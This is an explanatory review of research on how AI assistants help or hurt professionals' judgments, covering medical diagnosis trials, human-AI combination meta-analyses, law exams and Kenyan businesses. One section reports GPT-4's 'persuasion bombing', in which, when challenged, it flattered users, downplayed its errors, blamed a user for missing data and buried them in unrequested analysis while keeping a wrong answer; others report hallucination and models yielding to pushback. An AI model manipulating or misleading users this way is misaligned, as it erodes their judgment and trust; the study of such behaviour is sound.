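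Subspecialists who did not know which assessments had been written with AMIE preferred the assisted one in 46.7% of cases and the unaided one in 32.7%, and called the rest ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unaided ones, and important omissions in 17.8% and 37.4%. They judged the assisted assessments better on management plans and the choice of further tests, but saw no clear difference on diagnosis or on whether to refer the patient.

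The cardiologists also reported that AMIE produced a hallucination that was probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases, or seven patients. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that appeared nowhere in the scan reports, and withdrew it when the cardiologist asked about it. The true rate may be higher, because the count includes only hallucinations that a cardiologist noticed. Even so, the nine cardiologists' assessments contained fewer serious errors overall when they had AMIE's help.

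The study reports no score for AMIE working alone, so readers cannot tell how much of its advice the cardiologists left unused. The subspecialist graders also came from the institution where the team had developed AMIE's prompts, although different specialists had worked on the prompts.

Penda's clinics provide evidence from live patient care. Most of their clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. When the assistant gave advice only on request, reviewers found many cases in which clinicians ignored correct and useful advice. In January 2025, Penda rebuilt the assistant to run in the background on GPT-4o. It checked the record at each stage of a visit and showed a green tick, a yellow warning that the clinician could open or ignore, or a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

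Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians the new version, which examined every visit without clinicians having to ask, and compared nearly 40,000 visits. For the other half, the software logged the alerts it would have shown but didn't display them. At first the red alerts had little effect, and in both groups between 35% and 40% of visits ended with one unresolved. Some clinicians may not have seen or read the alerts, and others may have read them and decided not to act. Some also wrote up their notes late, so an alert could appear after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

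Penda's managers read the alerts, judged them generally good and set out to change the clinicians' habits. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and clinicians saw how often they resolved alerts compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because engineers also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds during the first month.

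Independent physicians then graded a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, after that first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from roughly 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error fell from 57% to 49%. During the first month, the reductions had been only 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

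Clinicians were right to ignore some of the alerts. Graders found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, and a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment. These grades are rough, since two physicians grading the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Even so, a clinician who obeyed every red alert would have changed many acceptable decisions.

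The evidence that patients benefited is weak. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients seen by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### When a person and a model beat the better of the two

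*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems predated chatbots. To combine results on different scales, the paper used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two conditions' averages by the standard deviation of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

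People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is the harder test, and the right one for an organisation that can choose between a person, a machine and a combination. An organisation that must keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons needs only the first comparison.

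The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the AI did, people with its help did much better than people without it (g = 0.74) but worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One study in the collection ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
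|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can look at a photograph again and see that the AI has mistaken one species for another, while a person who barely beats chance at judging hotel reviews can't spot the AI's errors this way and overrides it almost at random. This hypothesis fits the figures, but the pooled experiments did not test it.

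The dermatology trial gives reason for caution about assuming that expertise in general makes people better at sorting good advice from bad. The physicians were specialists working in their own field, and CORA was still more accurate than they were. Skill relative to the particular model seems to be what matters, so as models improve, experts can become less able to judge their advice without getting any worse at their jobs.

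Results also depended on the type of task. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, where people produced open-ended work such as text or images, the combinations did better (g = 0.19). That gain could be chance, because only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two types of task is unlikely to be due to chance.

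Vaccaro and colleagues attribute this to how people and AI divide the work. Writing a report takes some insight and a lot of routine drafting, so a person can supply the insight and leave the drafting to a machine. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between them, so the person could discard the better answer whenever the two disagreed. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

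How researchers score the work may add to the contrast between creation tasks and decisions. Graders can give a document marks for both the model's paragraphs and the author's, but they can only mark a choice right or wrong. The consulting experiment also showed that a well-written document can earn high marks when its conclusion is wrong, so some gains on creation tasks may overstate how well people and models perform together.

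Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the earlier review for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from that review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This supports the earlier explanation, though experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

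The researchers checked only small samples of what their agents extracted, so individual entries may be wrong. A bigger limitation is that the experiments measured the AI's performance on its own for only 171 of the 1,955 results. The rest can show that people improved with the AI, but not how much more they could have gained from it.

### Comparisons from late 2026

Models have become far stronger since GPT-4. In October 2026, Science published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that imitates a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. The researchers simulated patients from published cases. Both MAI-DxO and the human physicians in the study started with limited information and had to ask for the rest, whereas GPT-4 was given a tidy summary in the diagnosis trial.

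On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials did so 36% of the time, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The physicians were generalists, but hospitals usually give cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams, a point TechCrunch raised and 박 (2026) repeats in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. The simulation did not measure effects on patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, and a hospital study is planned.

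Microsoft's study compared MAI-DxO with physicians working without it, so it did not test assistance. The 47-point gap on the hard cases is what a generalist could gain by accepting every diagnosis the system offered. It is not known how much of that gap physicians would close in practice, but with GPT-4 they closed very little of a smaller gap.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested assistance in office work. Each participant spent a simulated day in a role at a fictional company, handling mail, chat and a calendar while language models played the colleagues. Success depended mostly on judgment about other people, such as whose approval a decision needed or what a customer could be told. A model graded each day against a list of requirements. In the main part of the human study, 21 American professionals did the same eight tasks, about half with an assistant running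 on OpenAI's Astra 6 and half without.

| | Requirements met | Days with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| People with the Astra 6 assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Astra 6 alone | 70.0% | 8.6% |
| Astra 6.2 alone | 79.1% | 54.0% |

The assistant raised people's scores by 20 points, and 19 of the 21 people improved. They still finished nearly 20 points behind Astra 6.2, but that comparison overstates how much of their assistant's ability they failed to use. Their assistant was an older, weaker model that could not open documents or spreadsheets and could take only a limited number of actions. The people were also new to the company and worked under a clock that ran at eight times normal speed. Barres and colleagues therefore treat the assisted score as a minimum.

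The closer comparison is with Astra 6 alone. The model met more of the requirements than people assisted by it, yet those people completed almost three times as many days without a single failure. They may have caught lapses that would have been a day's only failure. The choice of tasks could also explain the difference, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models, including Astra 6, had failed during development. With eight tasks, the result only justifies running a larger study.

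CoworkerBench also gives some idea of what people might still contribute. The researchers could grade 186 of the participants' simulated days on the same requirements as the models, and participants had the assistant on about two-thirds of those days. Across all 186 days, participants met 69% of the technical requirements, while the eleven models tested averaged 95%. On requirements of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, participants met 56% and the models averaged 57%, although Astra 6.2 did better than the participants on every kind of requirement.

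To use such differences, people would need to know which parts of the work they do well. These participants did not know this. They overestimated their own scores by 27 points on average, and their estimates were unrelated to their actual scores.

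## How a wrong answer displaces a correct judgment

An expert can do worse with an assistant than without one if she gives up a correct judgment for its wrong answer. Ignoring a right answer leaves her no worse off than before. Suppose a physician correctly suspects that a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung, but an assistant suggests an inflamed rib joint and gives reasons that fit most of the symptoms. Because this explanation is plausible, she looks less hard for others. She checks it by reading the sources the assistant cites or by asking the assistant to justify its answer, so all the evidence she checks comes from the assistant. The explanation seems to hold up, and she sends the patient home.

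Researchers have tested parts of this sequence on working professionals. They have good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but weaker evidence about which steps cause the harm.

### Errors in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and could choose to look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

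The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive sound recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

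| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Nobody had to consult ChatGPT, but about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication for physicians.

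The averages appear to cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the 14-point average loss implies a loss of about 28 points on the flawed cases. The loss was probably even larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, since those who didn't read it could not have been misled by it.

The trial had no unaided group, however, so the 28 points do not measure harm compared with working alone. Sound advice may have raised one group's scores while flawed advice lowered the other's. Suppose physicians scored 85% on those three cases with sound advice and 57% with flawed advice. The flawed advice lowered their scores by 18 points if they would have scored 75% alone, but it did no harm if they would have scored 57% alone, because the whole gap would then come from the help that sound advice gave. Qazi and colleagues showed that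 trained physicians' results depended heavily on whether the assistant was right, but they did not show how many physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis.

In the dermatology trial, CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. Physicians were right in 48 of these (52%) before they saw its answer and in 31 (34%) afterwards, so the wrong advice left them 18 percentage points below their unaided level. Some might have changed their minds on a second look even without advice, but probably not many, since physicians abandoned a right answer in only 6 of the 473 cases where CORA agreed with it. That comparison is imperfect because agreement itself discourages people from switching.

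Other health professionals have shown the same pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 participants in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

### Answers that cut the search short

Reading the assistant's answer early seems to make the problem worse. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Xu, one of the researchers, said this held even for physicians, who deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

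A physician in that position never reaches a correct diagnosis, so she has none to abandon. Adoption and resistance rates can't measure this kind of loss, and experiments that make everyone answer before seeing the advice may understate it in ordinary work, where people can open the assistant first.

The form of the advice may also affect how widely an expert searches. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without advice or to see GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. They left GPT-4's mistakes unchanged.

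| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no advice (95% interval) | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

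When the last column has a range, the two figures are for cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

Radiologists who saw a list of alternatives gave GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often than those who did not. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so people stop looking for others. They draw on research into fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. People who see such a diagram tend to overlook causes that it omits. In four of the 20 cases, the correct diagnosis was not on GPT-4's list.

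The radiologists recorded no first answer, so we can't tell whether any of them would have made the same mistake alone, and the figures in the last column are therefore not resistance rates. GPT-4 was wrong in five cases in one format, seven in another and four in the third. These were not always the same cases, so part of the difference between formats may come from the cases themselves.

Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch the model's errors. Their data support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which would help anyone who followed it. In cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning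 gave no significant advantage.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations should make an assistant's answers easier to check, because the expert can read the source instead of trusting the model. CORA uses a library of dermatology guidelines and a textbook. A search program selects the ten most relevant passages, and a language model answers from them and lists the ones it used.

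Physicians in the trial saw the cited passages with relevant sentences highlighted. Before deciding whether to change their own answer, they rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues told them to rate this separately from whether they believed that answer.

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
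| Adoption rate (CORA right, physician first wrong) | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Resistance rate (CORA wrong, physician first right) | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Physicians almost always kept their own correct answer when no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. When at least one citation did, they gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

A cited passage can be accurate and still mislead. In an invented example, a physician must decide how to treat rosacea in a pregnant woman. The assistant recommends the antibiotic doxycycline and cites a guideline that recommends it for rosacea. The passage covers the right disease and drug but not pregnancy, when doctors generally avoid doxycycline. A physician who checks only whether the passage matches the answer will find that it does. Chanda and colleagues think a citation like this may be more dangerous than none,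 because it makes the answer look verifiable.

Physicians still had good reason to pay attention to citations. When most of the physicians rating a question found a supportive citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% on the other questions. The table also covers 144 decisions in which a citation looked supportive and either CORA or the physician was right, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of them. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 101, so they would have done better by switching to CORA's answer every time. Trusting a supportive citation was a good rule on average, but it led to the 15 lost answers. Physicians had no reliable way to tell the 23 cases where the rule would fail from the 121 where it would work.

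The physicians would not have noticed the problem from their overall results either. Of the 46, 37 did better with CORA, eight did equally well and one did worse. Nobody told them which of CORA's answers were wrong. They had good reason to think the tool was helping them, as it was overall.

The two resistance rates are based on only 25 and 23 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 79% to 100% and from 17% to 53%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

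A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone who already doubted her own answer may have read them more generously. Her doubt would then explain both the rating and the switch. To settle this, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic. They also mention an earlier experiment in which even random citations raised people's trust in a model's answers. That is better evidence that citations themselves have an effect, but the participants were not experts, and the experiment measured their reported trust rather than their decisions.

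The trial's rules could have made physicians either more or less vulnerable to a wrong answer than in a clinic. Physicians were not supposed to consult colleagues, textbooks or other sources, so CORA's passages were their only outside evidence. In a clinic they could look elsewhere, though *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. But the researchers also removed the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and a respected title might have made the passages more convincing.

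### Asking the model to defend its answer

An expert can also check an answer by questioning the model, as some of the consultants in the brand case did. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues analysed their conversations with GPT-4, logging 4,339 prompts. Walsh puts the number of consultants at 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. The larger figure matches the number who had GPT-4 in the brand case, so the 72 are probably the three in ten who tried to check its answer in the chat. The others may have checked it against the interviews, or not at all.

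The researchers call GPT-4's response to being challenged "persuasion bombing". When a consultant first questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and analysis to support it. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of arguments. GPT-4 admitted errors but called them minor, and in one reply it suggested that the user had failed to provide any financial data. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own judgment.

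The extra material comes from the same system that made the original mistake, so it isn't independent support, even though it looks like it. It may also be less accurate. The Decoder describes a study by Hackenburg and colleagues of more than 91,000 conversations in which AI systems tried to persuade people. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to pack its messages with information, 62% of its statements were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

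Randazzo and colleagues' evidence is mainly about how GPT-4 replied. It does not show how many of the 72 participants favoured the right brand before GPT-4's arguments changed their minds. Many of the participants' prompts also asked for clarification or justification, and a model will naturally respond to such requests with arguments for its answer.

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, similarly says that models respond as people do when told to validate an answer. He also doubts that the case had a correct answer, but this objection is weaker because 84% of the unaided consultants chose the brand the researchers had intended. His strongest criticism is that the researchers studied a model from 2023.

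Researchers testing other models have often found the opposite fault. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models gave way to a fully argued rebuttal 56% of the time and to one type of casual challenge 84.5%. All but one were more likely to accept a counterargument when the user made it in conversation than when the researchers asked them to judge it neutrally.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tested how models respond when an expert disagrees with them. Across five models, accuracy fell from 87% to 79% on medical questions and from 86% to 77% on legal ones. Four others, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, were steadier on a smaller set of questions, changing 5% to 9% of their answers depending on the subject, but they also became less accurate.

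The results from the five models suggest that an expert can learn only a little by challenging an answer. On questions that the researchers had classed as high-confidence, the models were right 89% of the time before the challenge. The published figures imply that they then dropped about 13% of their right answers and 44% of their wrong ones. When a model kept its answer, that answer was right about 93% of the time, only slightly more often than before the challenge. When a model changed its answer, the first answer had been right in 71% of cases, so an expert who treated the change as proof of an error would usually have been mistaken.

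*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people answering difficult questions with a model's help were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with it. People may talk longer about questions they find hard, so this doesn't prove that the conversation misled them. But the finding casts some doubt on Riedl and Weidmann's view that people do better in conversation because they check the model's output for errors.

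### Planted errors and natural errors

One objection to trials like the one in Pakistan is that no real assistant behaves like the one the physicians used. Half of its recommendations contained errors, whereas CORA was wrong in one case in eight. Researchers who write the errors themselves can also make them unusually convincing.

The average loss depends on how often the assistant errs. If performance drops by 28 points in the cases where it errs, an assistant that errs in half of all cases lowers the average by 14 points compared with one that never errs. An assistant that errs in one case in eight lowers it by only 3.5 points. The 14-point figure should therefore not serve as a forecast for an ordinary clinic.

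Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that each error may do less harm when errors are frequent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tried to build trust before introducing errors. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. The experiment did not measure how the radiologists performed without suggestions, and the AI product did not exist.

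It is unclear whether planted errors are more convincing than natural ones. Qazi and colleagues made their planted errors subtle, which may have made them harder to notice than a typical ChatGPT mistake. But editing a wrong diagnosis into a sound recommendation may leave reasoning that no longer fits the diagnosis, which an attentive physician could notice.

Planted and natural errors can also affect different cases. CORA tended to fail on questions that physicians found difficult too. Before seeing its answer, physicians were right in 52% of the decisions where CORA was wrong and 73% of those where it was right. A researcher can plant an error in a case that nearly every physician would solve alone, so there are more correct judgments for it to displace. Planted errors will therefore probably do more damage than natural ones.

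Errors that were not designed to deceive can also displace correct judgments. CORA's wrong answers were of this kind, as were GPT-4's mistakes in the radiology experiment. By displacing correct answers, CORA's errors lowered physicians' accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, while corrected errors raised it by 14.9. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt the size of the loss in Pakistan, but not to doubt that wrong advice displaces correct judgments.

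Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot meant to help patients move from primary care to a specialist. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes physicians wrote with PreA's help from those they wrote without it. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that physicians were not directly adopting the chatbot's content. The test could reveal a general change in how physicians wrote or decided, but it would probably miss occasional misdiagnoses caused by bad advice. In the dermatology trial, CORA's wrong answers displaced a right one in about one decision in 43, which would be far too few to make a whole set of notes look different.

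## Which professionals gain and lose most

Beginners make many errors that a model could correct and few correct judgments that it could displace, so they have more to gain and less to lose from an assistant than specialists do. People who know a subject well may find it easier to see that a model's answer is wrong. But even an expert who is good at rejecting bad advice may gain little from an assistant, or do worse with one, because the expert makes few errors without it and may still accept some bad advice.

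The first effect can occur even when skilled and unskilled people behave the same way. As an invented example, suppose two experts judge the same 100 cases with a model that is right in 80 of them. Both have an adoption rate of 50% and a resistance rate of 60%. Suppose also that the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the expert is right or wrong.

| | Weaker expert | Stronger expert |
|---|---|---|
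| Right unaided | 50 | 90 |
| Expert wrong, model right | 40 | 8 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 4 |
| Expert right, model wrong | 10 | 18 |
| New errors | 4 | 7.2 |
| Right after advice | 66 | 86.8 |

The weaker expert gains 16 points and the stronger one loses about 3, although both respond to advice in the same way. The stronger expert would need a resistance rate of about 78% to avoid a loss. In practice the gap will usually be smaller, because models often fail on cases that experts also find hard, as CORA did in the dermatology trial. A strong expert therefore has fewer correct answers to lose when the model is wrong.

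### Law students

Choi and Schwarcz (2023) found a similar split in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, an early test of GPT-4 on law school exams. Students at the bottom of the class did much better with the model, while students at the top did worse. GPT-4 helped with simple multiple-choice questions but made no significant difference on complex essay questions.

In *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, Duncan (2023) describes 48 University of Minnesota law students who sat one exam unaided, received some training in writing prompts, and then sat a second exam with GPT-4. He reports that marks rose by 29% on average and by 45% among weaker students, but fell by 20% among top students. The researchers, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), later described the loss more mildly in *Lawyering in the Age of AI*, saying that GPT-4 had no effect or a slightly negative effect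 on top students.

As in the consulting experiment, comparing people's marks with their own earlier marks can exaggerate the split. If luck accounted for half of the variation in marks, then even if nobody used AI, students who scored 20 points above average on the first paper would score about 10 above on the second, and those who scored 20 below would score about 10 below.

GPT-4's results help explain why good students had little to gain. With basic prompts, it performed like a mediocre student, so strong students who adopted its answers would often have replaced better answers of their own. But with the best prompts, GPT-4 alone outperformed both the average student who worked without it and the average student who used it.

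Later models helped with more complex legal work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2025) tested two tools that addressed different weaknesses of GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-preview was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Vincent AI, a product for lawyers, retrieved legal sources and based its answer on them, much as CORA did with dermatology guidelines.

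127 law students from Minnesota and Michigan each completed six assignments, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit). Each student did two assignments unaided, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, according to the University of Michigan's law school magazine, Law Quadrangle (2025). The researchers randomly varied which tool, if any, each student used on each assignment, so they could compare work on the same assignment without relying on changes from one test to the next.

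Both o1-preview and Vincent raised the quality of the work on four of the six assignments. The gains were about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which covered the working paper. Neither tool improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement.

Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments, but the evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. The exception was the complaint, a task based on a single document, where students using o1-preview were more accurate. Students' work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent. Higher marks in this trial are therefore only weak evidence that students reached better legal judgments.

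*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that the weaker students again benefited most. They accounted for a disproportionate share of the quality gains from o1-preview, while Vincent mainly made them faster. Some strong students did worse with AI. The researchers call this "falling asleep at the wheel", meaning that people think less about a task when they leave it to the tool. That may be what happened, but the invented example shows that strong performers can do worse even when they are just as attentive.

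A third experiment from Minnesota looked at what happens when students already have a draft of their own. Nicholas Bednar, Schwarcz and two colleagues gave about 100 students a series of tasks on an unfamiliar legal rule, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Students who used AI to summarise the sources did 50% to 70% better on that task than those who worked unaided. They also did better on a later memo that everyone wrote without AI, although they could consult their AI-assisted summaries.

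Then all the students had 20 minutes to revise their memos with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker memos often improved, and stronger ones sometimes got worse. The students' marks moved closer together but their ranking stayed roughly the same, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. Its author, a consultant, had commented on a draft of the study's paper.

Some of the stronger students revised their memos with AI and handed in worse versions. But nobody revised without AI, so the experiment can't separate the model's effect from the effect of hurried rewriting. Random variation in the marking could also explain part of the pattern.

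Being good at a subject is also different from being good with the tool, so a single ranking from weak to strong can't capture both. In *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024), 121 university students did writing and data-analysis tasks with and without ChatGPT. About a third did not score higher on the writing task with ChatGPT, and these students generally had better grades, both overall and in econometrics (the statistics of economic data). The students who did improve had stronger mathematical and digital skills.

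### Business owners in Kenya

Among small businesses in Kenya, the stronger performers gained more from an AI assistant. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which of 640 entrepreneurs could use a business assistant built on GPT-4. They measured revenues and profits rather than asking graders to mark the owners' plans.

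On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while owners of strong businesses may have done more than 15% better. The two effects differed by over 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers were less certain about the gain than the loss.

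Luck in the starting figures would make weak performers look as if they had gained, so it might explain the exam results but can't explain this split.

Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and received similar advice. The researchers traced the difference in results to which suggestions the owners acted on. Suppose a baker asks how to increase her profits, and the assistant suggests lower prices, longer opening hours and deliveries to nearby offices. If she knows that flour and fuel already take most of what she earns on each loaf, she will not lower her prices. Another baker with the same costs might lower his because the advice sounds sensible, and lose money on every sale.

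This may explain why the legal and business results differ. A model can write most of an exam answer or a memo, so a weak student can hand in better work than her own without being able to judge it. The baker, by contrast, has to decide which of several suggestions fits her business. An assistant may therefore narrow the gap between weak and strong performers when its output can replace their work, and widen it when they have to choose among its suggestions. The consulting experiment fits the narrowing part of this explanation, since weaker consultants gained most on the product launch, where many people handed in GPT-4's text almost unchanged.

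The explanation is plausible but untested. The law students and the entrepreneurs also differed in their education, their incentives and how the researchers measured success. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving the same people the same problem and varying only whether the model supplied one finished answer or a set of options.

### Experience and wrong advice

The weaker Kenyan owners lost money by acting on the wrong suggestions. Radiology experiments test more directly whether experience helps people reject bad advice, because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong.

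In a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggested rating was wrong, the least experienced of the 27 radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time. The simulated AI was not a language model.

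Those figures don't separate resistance from skill, because the less experienced readers might have made some of the same errors unaided.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm, a bulge in the artery wall. The table shows how often readers correctly rated these scans as unremarkable.

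| Readers' experience | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

All three groups did about equally well on these scans unaided, so the difficulty of the scans doesn't explain why the inexperienced readers' performance dropped more. But each group had only three readers and 30 ratings, so one unusually trusting or stubborn person could change the result. The AI was an image-analysis system, not a language model.

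In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 Turbo write 15 fictional breast-imaging cases as text reports, each with an estimate of the risk of cancer. Two radiologists checked and edited the cases and agreed on the correct answers. Each case had one version with a sound estimate and another with a deliberately wrong one that differed by 33 to 80 percentage points.

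Twenty trainee radiologists each saw one version of every case and recommended a biopsy, more imaging, early follow-up or routine screening. Ten were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

| | Sound estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage trainees, all cases | 77.3% correct | 45.3% correct |
| Advanced trainees, all cases | 90.7% correct | 89.3% correct |
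| Early-stage trainees, cancers only | 92.0% correct | 48.0% correct |
| Advanced trainees, cancers only | 88.0% correct | 96.0% correct |

The wrong estimates hurt the early-stage trainees most on cancer cases, where an estimate that was too low could lead them to skip a biopsy. The advanced trainees' overall scores with sound and wrong estimates differed by one answer in 75. They scored higher on cancers when the estimate was wrong, but that result is based on only 25 answers in each column and could easily be chance.

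The advanced trainees also recognised which estimates were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence was 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 among early-stage trainees.

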